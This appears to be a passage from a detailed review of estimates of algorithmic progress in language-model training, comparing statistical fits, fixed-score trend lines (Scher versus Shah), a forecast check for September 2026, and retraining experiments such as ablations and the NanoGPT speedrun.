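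Small changes in k have a large effect on g because k enters the calculation twice. Suppose frontier capability rises 0.55 units a year while training compute grows 4.5-fold. The natural logarithm of 4.5 is about 1.5, so with a k of 0.20 the extra compute accounts for 0.30 units and leaves 0.25 for better methods. Dividing 0.25 by 0.20 and taking the exponential gives a g of 3.5. With a k of 0.12, compute accounts for only 0.18 units and leaves 0.37 for methods. Each of those units also corresponds to more compute, because 0.37 is divided by 0.12 rather than 0.20. This gives a g of about 22, so lowering k by 40% raises g about sixfold.

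The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. The last row of the table has the opposite problem. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting a line through all of them attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. That makes k too high and g too low. When the researchers instead estimated the effects of compute and time in one regression, they got 20× a year, with an interval of 7× to 40×. The same test scores thus give anything from 2.7× to 20×, depending on the treatment of k. The equation also assumes that better methods don't change k. If they raise it, the saving will be larger in big training runs than in small ones.

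These figures track the most capable models of each period. The researchers also tracked the most efficient models, meaning those with the highest b regardless of capability, and found a rate of about 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×. This rate may be the better guide to replacement cost, because a rival trying to match an old model would want the most efficient recipe it could learn, which may not be the one behind the most capable model.

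An appendix to the paper estimates the yearly fall in compute without using k. The researchers grouped models into narrow bands of capability. In each band, they identified the first model and every later model that needed less compute than any before it, then fitted a line through those records. The ten bands with enough models gave estimates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a similar method for its faster estimate.

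The median agrees fairly well with the main result, but the individual figures are fragile. Each line passes through only a few models, and the bands overlap, so the ten estimates aren't independent. Two models released close together can also produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that fivefold saving would become a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. The researchers consider this approach less reliable than their main one and use it only as a check.

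### Progress that companies share and progress they keep

A third study measures the differences between developers directly. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and corrected them so that random guessing scores zero. Their regression splits each score into four parts:

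log-odds of score = constant + β_c × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score, so 50% becomes 0 and 73% becomes about 1. The period effect represents progress that all developers share. The developer effect, the study's "secret sauce", is the advantage that one company's models have over others with the same compute. Including it answers part of Whitfill's objection, because a company that is always more efficient no longer distorts the estimated effect of compute. Changes within a company can still distort it, such as when a lab improves its methods and then decides to train a larger model.

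In this regression, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Release in the last period (mid-2024 to early 2025) rather than the first (late 2022 to mid-2023) adds 0.69. Shared progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are a little over a year and a half apart, so this is roughly 3.5× a year, close to the older estimate from WikiText.

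The yearly figure is less reliable than it looks. The middle period has almost the same effect as the last one, which would mean that all the shared progress came early and then stopped. When Mertens and colleagues keep only the 122 models from major developers and split them by training compute, their coefficients imply shared progress of under 2× for the smaller half and about 50× for the larger half. Most of that difference arises because the estimated effect of compute is less than half as large among the larger models. Shared progress was 11× instead of 7.5× on a test of competition mathematics, so the rate also depends on the skill tested.

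Developers differed by a factor of up to 61 in how efficiently they turned compute into performance. Microsoft was close to the top, at about 60 times the efficiency of small developers, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as they were. Even within a company, after allowing for release date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. But these estimates count only the compute used to train each model itself. Microsoft's Phi models were trained partly on text written by larger models, whose compute isn't counted.

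Mertens and colleagues then compared two kinds of progress. The first column of the table below shows how the best score rose from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second tracks the smallest model from a major developer that could pass a low threshold of 15%, which went from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
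| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Other features of the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, training compute grew by a factor of about 5,000, which can account for the whole improvement. The study attributes 80% to 90% of frontier models' performance to compute. The pattern is reversed at the 15% threshold, where required compute fell 50-fold in at most 26 months, or at least 6× a year. Shared and company-specific methods contributed about equally to that fall. If small developers are included, the fall is close to 8,000-fold, a result the paper mentions only in passing.

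This suggests that the cost of replacing a released model falls quickly if it is well below the frontier and more slowly if it is at the frontier. Many developers can afford to experiment with small training runs, so someone is likely to find a much cheaper way to reach a modest score, but few can experiment at the largest scale. A rival trying to match a frontier model also can't rely on one company's unusually efficient recipe for small models, and may have to wait for progress that everyone shares. Closing a tenfold gap on a fixed budget takes 22 months if progress is 3.5× a year and 15 months if it is 6×.

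Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model it had already trained, then training the smaller version on the larger one's outputs. The study counts only the compute used in that last step. Training the larger model took several times as much compute as training Flan-UL2, so a rival starting from nothing could not have made Minitron with a fiftieth of Flan-UL2's compute. A rival that could download a suitable larger model might have come much closer to that figure, but the savings would then have depended on someone's earlier release.

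The result for frontier models depends on doubtful estimates of compute. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size or training data, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. They also repeated the analysis without such estimates, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model. Compute was still the largest contributor, at 1.5 log-odds against 0.7 for shared progress. But their figure for DeepSeek-V3's compute, about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, matches a count of all 671 billion of its weights. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with only 37 billion active weights, and counting only those gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴. With the same fitted slope, compute would then contribute only about 0.5, less than shared progress. Correcting every such model would also change the slope, so the true split is unclear, but the evidence that compute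 dominates at the frontier is weaker than the headline figure suggests.

The study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, because it lacks data on the compute they use during those steps. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, so they can't show how fast the cost of matching that model fell later. Slow depreciation at the frontier is inferred from how the best models improved, and testing it requires tracking what later developers spent to match them.

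## Tracking the cheapest model to reach a fixed score

A more direct measure of depreciation is how much compute later developers used to match an earlier model. The *Rosetta Stone* appendix draws a line through the models that reached a given score with less training compute than any before them. The slope gives the annual efficiency factor.

This comes closer to the depreciation question than the statistical fits do, because the line tracks how much compute it takes to replace a model. It doesn't require an estimate of how much capability rises with compute, which caused most of the uncertainty in the Rosetta Stone paper. But the records belong to whichever developers had the best methods at the time, so the line understates the compute a rival with worse methods would need. The line may also overstate the minimum compute needed, because developers rarely try to reach an old score with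 as little training as possible, and a smaller run may have been feasible all along.

### Scher's estimate

Aaron Scher of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this method in December 2025 to language models released since March 2023. The compute estimates came from Epoch AI's database. The scores came from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, which at that time averaged ten widely used tests. Scher set thresholds five points apart and fitted a line for each one that had at least two records:

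| Score reached | Period covered | Models on the line | Annual efficiency factor (g) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 7 | 16 |
| 10 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 3 | 70 |
| 15 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 6 | 11 |
| 20 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 8 | 9 |
| 25 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 7 | 210 |
| 30 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 5 | 17 |
| 35 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 5 | 26 |
| 40 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 6 | 17 |
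| 45 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 6 | 30,000 |
| 50 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2 | 2 |
| 55 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2 | 11 |
| 60 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2 | 6 |

The median of these rates is 16× a year, a halving time of 2.9 months. Scher also averaged the logarithms of the rates, using subjective weights that were zero for the top three thresholds. The result was 57× a year, which he rounds to 60×, a halving time of two months. For the rival with a fixed budget and a tenth of the leader's compute, the time to catch up (T) is ten months at the first rate and seven at the second.

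The median is a safer summary than the weighted average because most of the difference between them comes from two rows. Without the threshold of 45, the weighted average falls from 57× to about 25×. Without the threshold of 25 as well, it falls to 17×, almost the same as the median.

The figure of 30,000× a year is extrapolated from a line for a score of 45 that covers less than seven months, during which the compute required fell about 300-fold. When Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, the threshold of 50 gave a rate of more than 10¹⁶× a year. With only the most certain estimates, the threshold of 10 gave 1.2× a year.

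One or two small models probably supply the last point for most rows in the table, since three of the lines end on July 15, 2025, and five end on September 10. An error in one of their compute estimates would therefore affect several rates at once. The method is especially vulnerable to such errors because it selects the lowest compute estimates. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× a year because Epoch AI's database had wrong estimates for a couple of models, which Scher then corrected.

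Scher tested how much single models mattered by removing each one in turn and recalculating the line. The rate changed only moderately at about half the thresholds, but at others it depended heavily on a single model. At a threshold of 10, where three models set the line, removing one could give a rate from 1.2× to 10 million×. The range was about 21× to 9,500× at 35 and about 9× to 17,000× at 40. Restricting the data to models released since July 2024 left the median at about 17×, and most other ways of filtering it gave between 10× and 100×.

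Taking the earlier literature into account, Scher put the likely rate at 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. The rival in the example needs nine months at 20×, 40 months at 2×, and five months at 200×.

### Two pairs of models

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that takes 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and Scher added 10% for later training, which brings the total to 8.6 × 10²⁴. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights on each token, took 7.8 × 10²³ operations to train. Alibaba released it 7.5 months later, and it did better than the older model on most tests.

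The compute fell 11-fold in that time, equivalent to a g of about 46. At a rate of 57×, the same fall would have taken 7.1 months. Because both models come from one company, differences between developers can't explain the reduction. But Scher chose the pair partly because both models were among the most compute-efficient, so the pair is not typical.

The newer model also gets some of its advantage from reasoning at length before it answers. It produced about 60 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, against 8.5 million for Qwen2.5-72B, and Scher estimated that this cost $38 instead of $3.40. Although it cost more to run, the newer model needed only about a third as many operations as the older one, assuming two operations per active weight for each token. The base versions of the two models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and reason, also performed about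 equally well, so reasoning can't account for the whole saving.

Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b gives a much lower rate, 2× to 5× a year. It holds compute fixed, rather than the score, and measures how much performance improved. GPT-3 uses all 175 billion of its parameters on every token, while OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion, so the same amount of compute could train gpt-oss-20b on far more text. Epoch AI estimated roughly how much more compute OpenAI would have needed to reach gpt-oss-20b's MMLU score with GPT-3's methods, based on the relationship between training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's other non-reasoning GPT models.

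The models are a little over five years apart, so the annual rate corresponds to a total saving of between about 40-fold and 4,000-fold. The rate might be lower than Scher's for three reasons. Most of the period came before the models in his data, when progress may have been slower. MMLU has a ceiling, which hides some of the improvement in models that score near it. The later GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, which makes the measured saving too small.

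### Objections to the fast estimates

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, argued that Scher's result depended on two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers he thought had made up for weaker methods by using a lot of compute. A line that starts with such a model falls steeply as soon as a more efficient model reaches the same score. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a week after Grok 3, reached the same threshold with roughly a tenth of Grok 3's estimated compute. Scher agreed that methods had not improved tenfold in a week.

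But when Scher removed both models, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell only from 57× to 44×. At the threshold of 45, the rate was still over 3,000× without Grok 3. Shah accepted that the two models were not responsible for the result, although he thought the drop in the weighted average was large for such a small change in the data.

Shah also suggested using separate rates for catching up with inefficient models and with efficient ones. This matters for open weights because Llama 3.1 405B is a released model. When a developer uses more compute than necessary, part of the apparent depreciation has already happened on the day of release. Suppose the best methods available at release could produce an equal model with a fifth of the compute. A rival using those methods with a tenth of the developer's compute budget would face a twofold gap instead of a tenfold one. If the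 compute needed fell 16× a year and the rival's budget stayed fixed, it would catch up in three months instead of ten.

Missing data could have a similar effect. OpenAI's o1 came out before Grok 3 and would have been the first model at that level, but the database had no usable estimate of its compute. If o1 took less compute than Grok 3, the true line starts lower and falls more slowly. Scher's data also include few weak models from before GPT-4. GPT-4 is the first model there to pass each of the four lowest thresholds, though earlier models had probably passed some of them. But gaps in the data can hide later records, which would make the measured rate too low, and Shah expected missing closed models to have this effect more often.

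The scores may favor newer models. Developers increasingly train for well-known tests, and test questions end up in training data. Several of the tests in the index also involve using software tools over many steps, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. Scher accepted these limitations. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho says that training for tests should make people only slightly more skeptical of estimates of fast progress, because the improvements carry over to other tasks to some extent.

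Shah and Scher disagreed more about reasoning models. Shah argued that training compute used to be a good measure of what a capability cost, but that reasoning models shift part of the cost to running the model. Scher answered that reasoning is an improvement in method like the transformer, and that running costs are fairly small compared with many attackers' budgets. He cited a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replied that running costs still mattered for most economically useful work. His point has some force for a rival that is short of chips, because a model that needs little compute to train but must generate long answers uses the same scarce chips when it runs.

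A short trend line that begins with ordinary models and ends with reasoning models can also greatly exaggerate the long-run trend. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning methods developers adopted around September 2024 cut the initial training needed for the same performance by a factor of roughly ten. Over two years, this one-time saving adds a factor of about 3.2 a year to the trend, but over seven months it would by itself give a rate of about 50× a year.

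These methods also require extra training, which Scher's data mostly exclude. He assumed that this later training (post-training) took less than 10% as much compute as the initial training for the great majority of models. Epoch AI's estimate of about 1% for most models until recently supports this for the older ones, but the share has since grown. Geopolitechs' *What DeepSeek V3.2 Really Tells Us* reports that DeepSeek's post-training budget for that model was more than 10% of the cost of the initial training. An omission of that size makes little difference to a 16-fold fall. But if a newer model used as much compute for post-training as for initial training, its total training compute would be double the recorded figure, and the measured fall would be twice as large as the real one.

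Finally, Scher counted distilled models, whose recorded compute excludes the training of the larger "teacher" models they learned from. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with only 3% of the teacher's training compute. Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B partly on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models. Scher included distilled models because developers will normally use existing models to train new ones, though a rival would need access to a suitable teacher to do the same.

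Scher was not convinced by *Rosetta Stone*'s argument that fixed-score lines rest on too little data, since the paper's own main estimate came from just 12 models. Shah answered that the wide spread of results was a worse problem than the number of models. Scher agreed that nobody should trust a particular figure from the method, but noted that even most of the lower results were above the older estimate of 3×. Shah also thought 3× was too low, which left a fairly small disagreement between them. Scher's disagreement with Anson Ho was also fairly small. Ho's best guess is 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

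### The forecast for September 2026

Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on September 29, 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Scher's data gave it an index score of 65.9. Scher also predicted that one year later, the least compute used to train a model that scores at least 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ operations, a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³, a fall of about 13-fold, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. Shah expected even this smaller fall to overstate real progress, for the reasons above.

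Changes to the index make the result hard to judge. In January 2026, version 4.0 replaced the scale Scher had used, according to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It dropped three of the older tests and added harder ones on office work, physics and factual knowledge. VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below on the new scale, compared with 73 on the old one. The index had changed several more times by the deadline. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B A3B scored 43 on version 4.0, but Artificial Analysis later listed it at 32 on version 4.1.1 (*Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs MiMo-V2-Flash*) and 19 on version 4.3 (*DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B*). A score of 65 was therefore far harder to reach in September 2026 than Scher intended.

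A fairer test is whether a cheaper model matched DeepSeek's on the same version of the index. It is not certain which DeepSeek model earned the original 65.9. Design for Online's *DeepSeek*, which republishes Artificial Analysis's figures, lists V3.2-Exp at 32.9 in April 2026, when version 4.0 was in use. The final V3.2, which Artificial Analysis's *DeepSeek V3.2* dates to December 1, 2025, scored 42 on that version. The change of scale lowered the top scores by about a third. A similar reduction would take 65.9 to about 45, which is closer to 42 than to 32.9. The original score therefore probably belonged to the final V3.2, so 42 is the better target.

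Qwen3.6 35B A3B passed that target with a score of 43. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B* gives the model's release date as April 16, 2026, more than five months before the deadline. The model uses about 3 billion weights on each token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, the initial training took about 6.5 × 10²³ operations, roughly a sixth of DeepSeek's figure. That is within both forecasters' intervals but above both central predictions. To match Shah's central prediction, Alibaba would have had to train the model on about 17 trillion tokens, and to match Scher's, about 11 trillion.

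The forecast was about the model that needed the least compute to reach the score. Another model may have needed less than Alibaba's by September, so sixfold is best treated as a minimum for the year. By this count, the compute required fell faster than 3× a year. But the size of the fall depends on how much post-training Alibaba did. If post-training took as many operations as the initial training, the fall was only about threefold.

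Models with the same score can also differ in how much they know. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium setting, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B. Both scored 42 on the index, and the smaller Qwen model was better at tasks that use tools. But on a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers, Qwen scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. Artificial Analysis attributes such gaps to model size and says that more reasoning can't close them. A small model trained to match a large one's average score would still lack much of the large model's factual knowledge, so a rival would need more compute than these lines suggest to fully replace the large one.

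## Retraining experiments and why the estimates disagree

The fits and trend lines so far rely on models that companies trained for their own purposes, often with undisclosed data and uncertain amounts of compute. In a retraining experiment, one team trains old and new designs itself, counts the operations, and chooses what to hold fixed. This prevents differences between laboratories, Whitfill's main objection to the statistical studies, from distorting the result. But few researchers outside the large companies can afford more than small training runs.

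Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, ran an early retraining experiment on image recognition. They measured how little compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 program that set off the current interest in neural networks, at 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet with five guesses allowed per picture. For each design, they multiplied the operations per picture by the number of training pictures and the number of passes through them needed to reach that accuracy. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, so it needed 44 times less compute. They report this as a halving time of 16 months, which is a g of about 1.7. At that rate, a rival with a fixed budget and a tenth of the leader's compute would need 53 months to catch up.

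Even in a controlled experiment, small choices affected the measured saving in compute. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. When Hernandez and Brown changed how quickly the weight adjustments shrank during training, the measured saving often rose two- to fourfold. Erdil and Besiroglu showed that the choice of target also matters. Progress also varied between tasks. In machine translation, the transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, which means the compute needed halved about every six months.

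Hernandez and Brown thought their method underestimated progress because it leaves out the advances that first made AlexNet's accuracy possible. That omission doesn't matter for replacement cost, which concerns only abilities somebody already has.

### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran similar experiments on language models to find out which innovations produced the 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues' rate implies for 2012 to 2023.

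They started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million weights and replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler alternative. Researchers call this an ablation. Each time, they measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. That factor is the component's compute-equivalent gain:

| Component | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- |
| Normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range | 1.9× |
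| Optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight adjustments | 1.7× |
| Positional encoding, which represents the order of the tokens | 1.4× |
| Activation function, a simple curve applied to values inside each layer | 1.2× |
| Learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the adjustments over time | under 1.05× |

Together, these changes produce a smaller gain than the product of their separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed all the changes in the table at once, except the optimizer, they measured a combined gain of 1.33×, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 3.55×. They also compared the full modern transformer with an LSTM, the standard design for language before 2017, and measured a gain of 7.9× instead of the 21.7× expected from multiplication.

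Their explanation is that components suit the designs they were made for. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping it in would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Multiplying the published gains for separate innovations is therefore likely to overestimate total progress.

Some innovations were too hard to test in small runs, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies: about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, up to 3× for better data, and about 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these together and then by 7.9 gives about 76×, which is almost 300 times too small to explain a 22,000-fold saving.

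### Savings that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing factor by varying the size of the training run. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a transformer relates the tokens to one another directly. They trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted this formula to each:

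loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows as runs get larger. On the fitted lines, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

The exponents also show how quickly the saving grows. At equal loss, the LSTM's compute is proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The saving is the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's, so it grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute raises the saving about 2.4-fold. An innovation whose gain changes with the size of the run is scale-dependent. The smaller components in the table were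 not scale-dependent. A transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so those components save about the same proportion of compute in every run.

The other scale-dependent innovation was a correction to how developers divided compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into more parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that following the older advice would have increased the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²², and about 7 at 10²³. These figures are upper estimates of the historical saving, because it is unclear how many developers had followed Kaplan's advice.

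Gundlach and colleagues then extended both results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they took as the size of a notable training run in 2023. At that scale, the transformer accounts for a 352× gain, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7×, and everything else they counted for about 2.6×. Together, these multiply to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year over eleven years. Because the factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. On a log scale, the transformer contributed 72% of the gain and the Chinchilla correction 16%, so 88% came from scale-dependent innovations.

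The transformer still helps in small runs, though less, so they don't lose the full 88% of the gain. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total saving was about 20×, or 1.3× a year.

The total that Gundlach and colleagues account for differs between versions of their paper. It is 6,930× in the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and 3,360× in the latest version. The 22,000× they set out to explain is about 6.5 times the latest figure. The scale-dependent share is close to 90% in both versions.

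The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, while an earlier version of the paper extended the results to about 10²³. Even the latest version extends the LSTM's trend by about five orders of magnitude. The final experiments took three days on eight chips of an older type. If the true difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485× to 35,860×. The annual rate is much less sensitive to this difference, ranging only from 1.8× to 2.6× over the eleven years.

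The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, while very few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Better LSTM training settings might narrow the gap. At the scale of 2017 training runs, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain at 77×, compared with another group's estimate of 20× to 50× for slightly larger runs and the 7× in Ho and colleagues' preprint.

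Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year and only makes it larger. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at 2×.

Estimates for a released model should start from the method its developer used. Llama 3.1 405B is already a transformer, and Meta trained it two years after the Chinchilla study, so the two innovations behind 88% of the historical gain can't reduce the compute needed to match it. Only improvements since 2024 can do that, and they could be faster or slower than the historical rate of 2.1× a year, which is therefore a poor forecast for this model.

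### A race to train a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants train on a fixed dataset with eight H100 chips until the model reaches a loss of 3.28. The model can use at most about 124 million weights per token, the number in the smallest GPT-2. Every record comes with its code and training curves, so outsiders can see where the improvement came from.

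The starting program took 45 minutes in 2024. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the early records, which cut the time to 7.8 minutes through changes such as a new optimizer called Muon. Developers later used Muon to train Kimi K2, a large Chinese open-weight model, so at least one of these innovations worked far beyond the competition. *Aster* (2026) reports that the record had reached 95.2 seconds by February 2026, about 28 times faster than the starting program, and describes an AI system that removed the last 1.6 seconds.

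Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used AI models to estimate how many operations each record needed. Nearly all the improvement came from using fewer operations, while better use of the chips contributed about 1.1×. Gundlach estimates progress at 1.61× a year with the data and model size held fixed.

That figure depends on the period chosen. Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2's release in 2019, but contestants achieved it in about two years, which would make the rate roughly 5× a year. The longer period is partly reasonable, because some early records came from adding methods that researchers had published years before. But using it also assumes that the starting program was no more efficient than GPT-2's original training method.

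Gundlach compares the result with 1.58× a year from the earlier experiments, based on a 155-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 for runs of 10¹⁸ operations. That rate also depends on the choice of dates. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* spreads the same gain over 2017 to 2025 and gets 1.9× a year, or a halving time of about 13 months.

The speedrun is also limited evidence because contestants tune their programs for one loss on one dataset, and the competition's founder has said that some of the tricks probably won't work in larger models. But the gains were similar in a version of the competition for models of about 350 million weights.

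Fixing the dataset excludes better data, one of the main ways developers improve their models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public training recipe and a public dataset, then trained models on combinations of the two using up to 10¹⁹ operations. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered scrape of the web. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests rather than by loss, because losses on different datasets can't be compared.

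Over the six years, better data alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes alone reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying these gives a factor of 44, but the 2025 recipe and dataset together reduced compute by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57 a year. The separate gains also overstated the combined gain in the ablations.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design mattered little. They think much of its value came from making large runs possible, by keeping training stable and within memory limits. Small runs seldom have trouble with either, so Patel and Han's experiment can't measure this benefit. Better data may also be less useful in large runs. Poor text uses up a small model's limited capacity, but a large model can learn from nearly all text, and very strict filtering may leave it with too little training data.

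### From 1.6× to 60× a year

The experiments give rates far below most of the figures from released models, partly because they count different things:

| Estimate | g | Measure of performance | Improvements included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach, speedrun | 1.6 | Predicting text | Design and training method in small runs |
| Patel and Han | 1.6 | Ten easy tests | Public recipes and data in small runs |
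| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Predicting text | Design and the split between parameters and data, extrapolated to large runs |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 | Predicting text | All improvements in initial training |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 38 tests | Nearly all improvements, including some from later training |
| Scher | 16 to 57 | Index of ten tests | Nearly all improvements, in the cheapest models |

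Anson Ho found the high figures hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart and have broadly similar designs, yet at 10× a year, training would have become about a million times more efficient in that time.

Better data is one likely explanation. Beren Millidge argued for it in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). In Ho's summary, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often machine-written text, aimed at the tasks they want their models to do well. They also spend a great deal on data. Surge AI, which sells it, has had revenue of over $1 billion. Patel and Han's experiment covers only a small part of this shift, since most of their datasets are selected from the same public web scrapes and none of their comparisons tested data written by experts or other models.

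Data can also make a model better at a particular test without making it much better in general. Patel and Han found that models trained on the Pile, a varied dataset that includes research papers, code and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Their tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in everyday English, and court opinions and patents probably helped little with those. Choosing data that resembles a well-known test instead raises scores on that test, so the compute needed to reach a given score appears to fall faster than it really does.

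Distillation also lowers the measured compute, because most datasets leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. The retraining experiments also miss the gains from post-training, because they stop after the initial training. In one study that Ho cites, the estimated gain from a single post-training technique was usually 5× to 30×.

Together, these effects could plausibly account for most of the difference. Gundlach estimates that including better use of data raises the speedrun figure from 1.6× to about 2.2× a year. The roughly tenfold gain from reasoning models, spread over two years, brings the rate to 7×. If distillation gave another tenfold gain over the same two years, the rate would be about 22×, above Scher's median of 16×. This calculation is only an illustration, and one-time gains can't continue at the same pace. Ho isn't sure that these effects add up to the difference,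 because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and machine-written data and still found very fast progress.

Scale dependence can explain only some of the remainder. Ho notes that models improved in the year before his review even though their training compute hardly grew. Better data explains this more easily than innovations that need larger runs do.

Estimates can also seem to agree when they measure different things. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that this is true of three figures that seem to confirm one another: Epoch AI's halving time of eight months, a guess of 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3× a year based on the prices of open models.

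Byrnes attributes much of the Epoch AI figure to scale dependence, as developers gained more from the transformer as they trained larger ones. Amodei's figure may count some hardware progress twice, first as extra chips and again as algorithmic progress, if it includes the work of keeping those chips efficient. When a company buys more chips, its chips may spend more time waiting for data, and engineers then have to restore the old level of efficiency. The price-based figure is about the cost of running models, which Byrnes thinks fell mainly because developers distilled large models into small ones.

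Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have probably produced a total gain of less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This is a rough guess, because Byrnes wrote the piece quickly and claims no expertise in training language models. But in the ablations, too, most individual changes to the transformer saved little compute.

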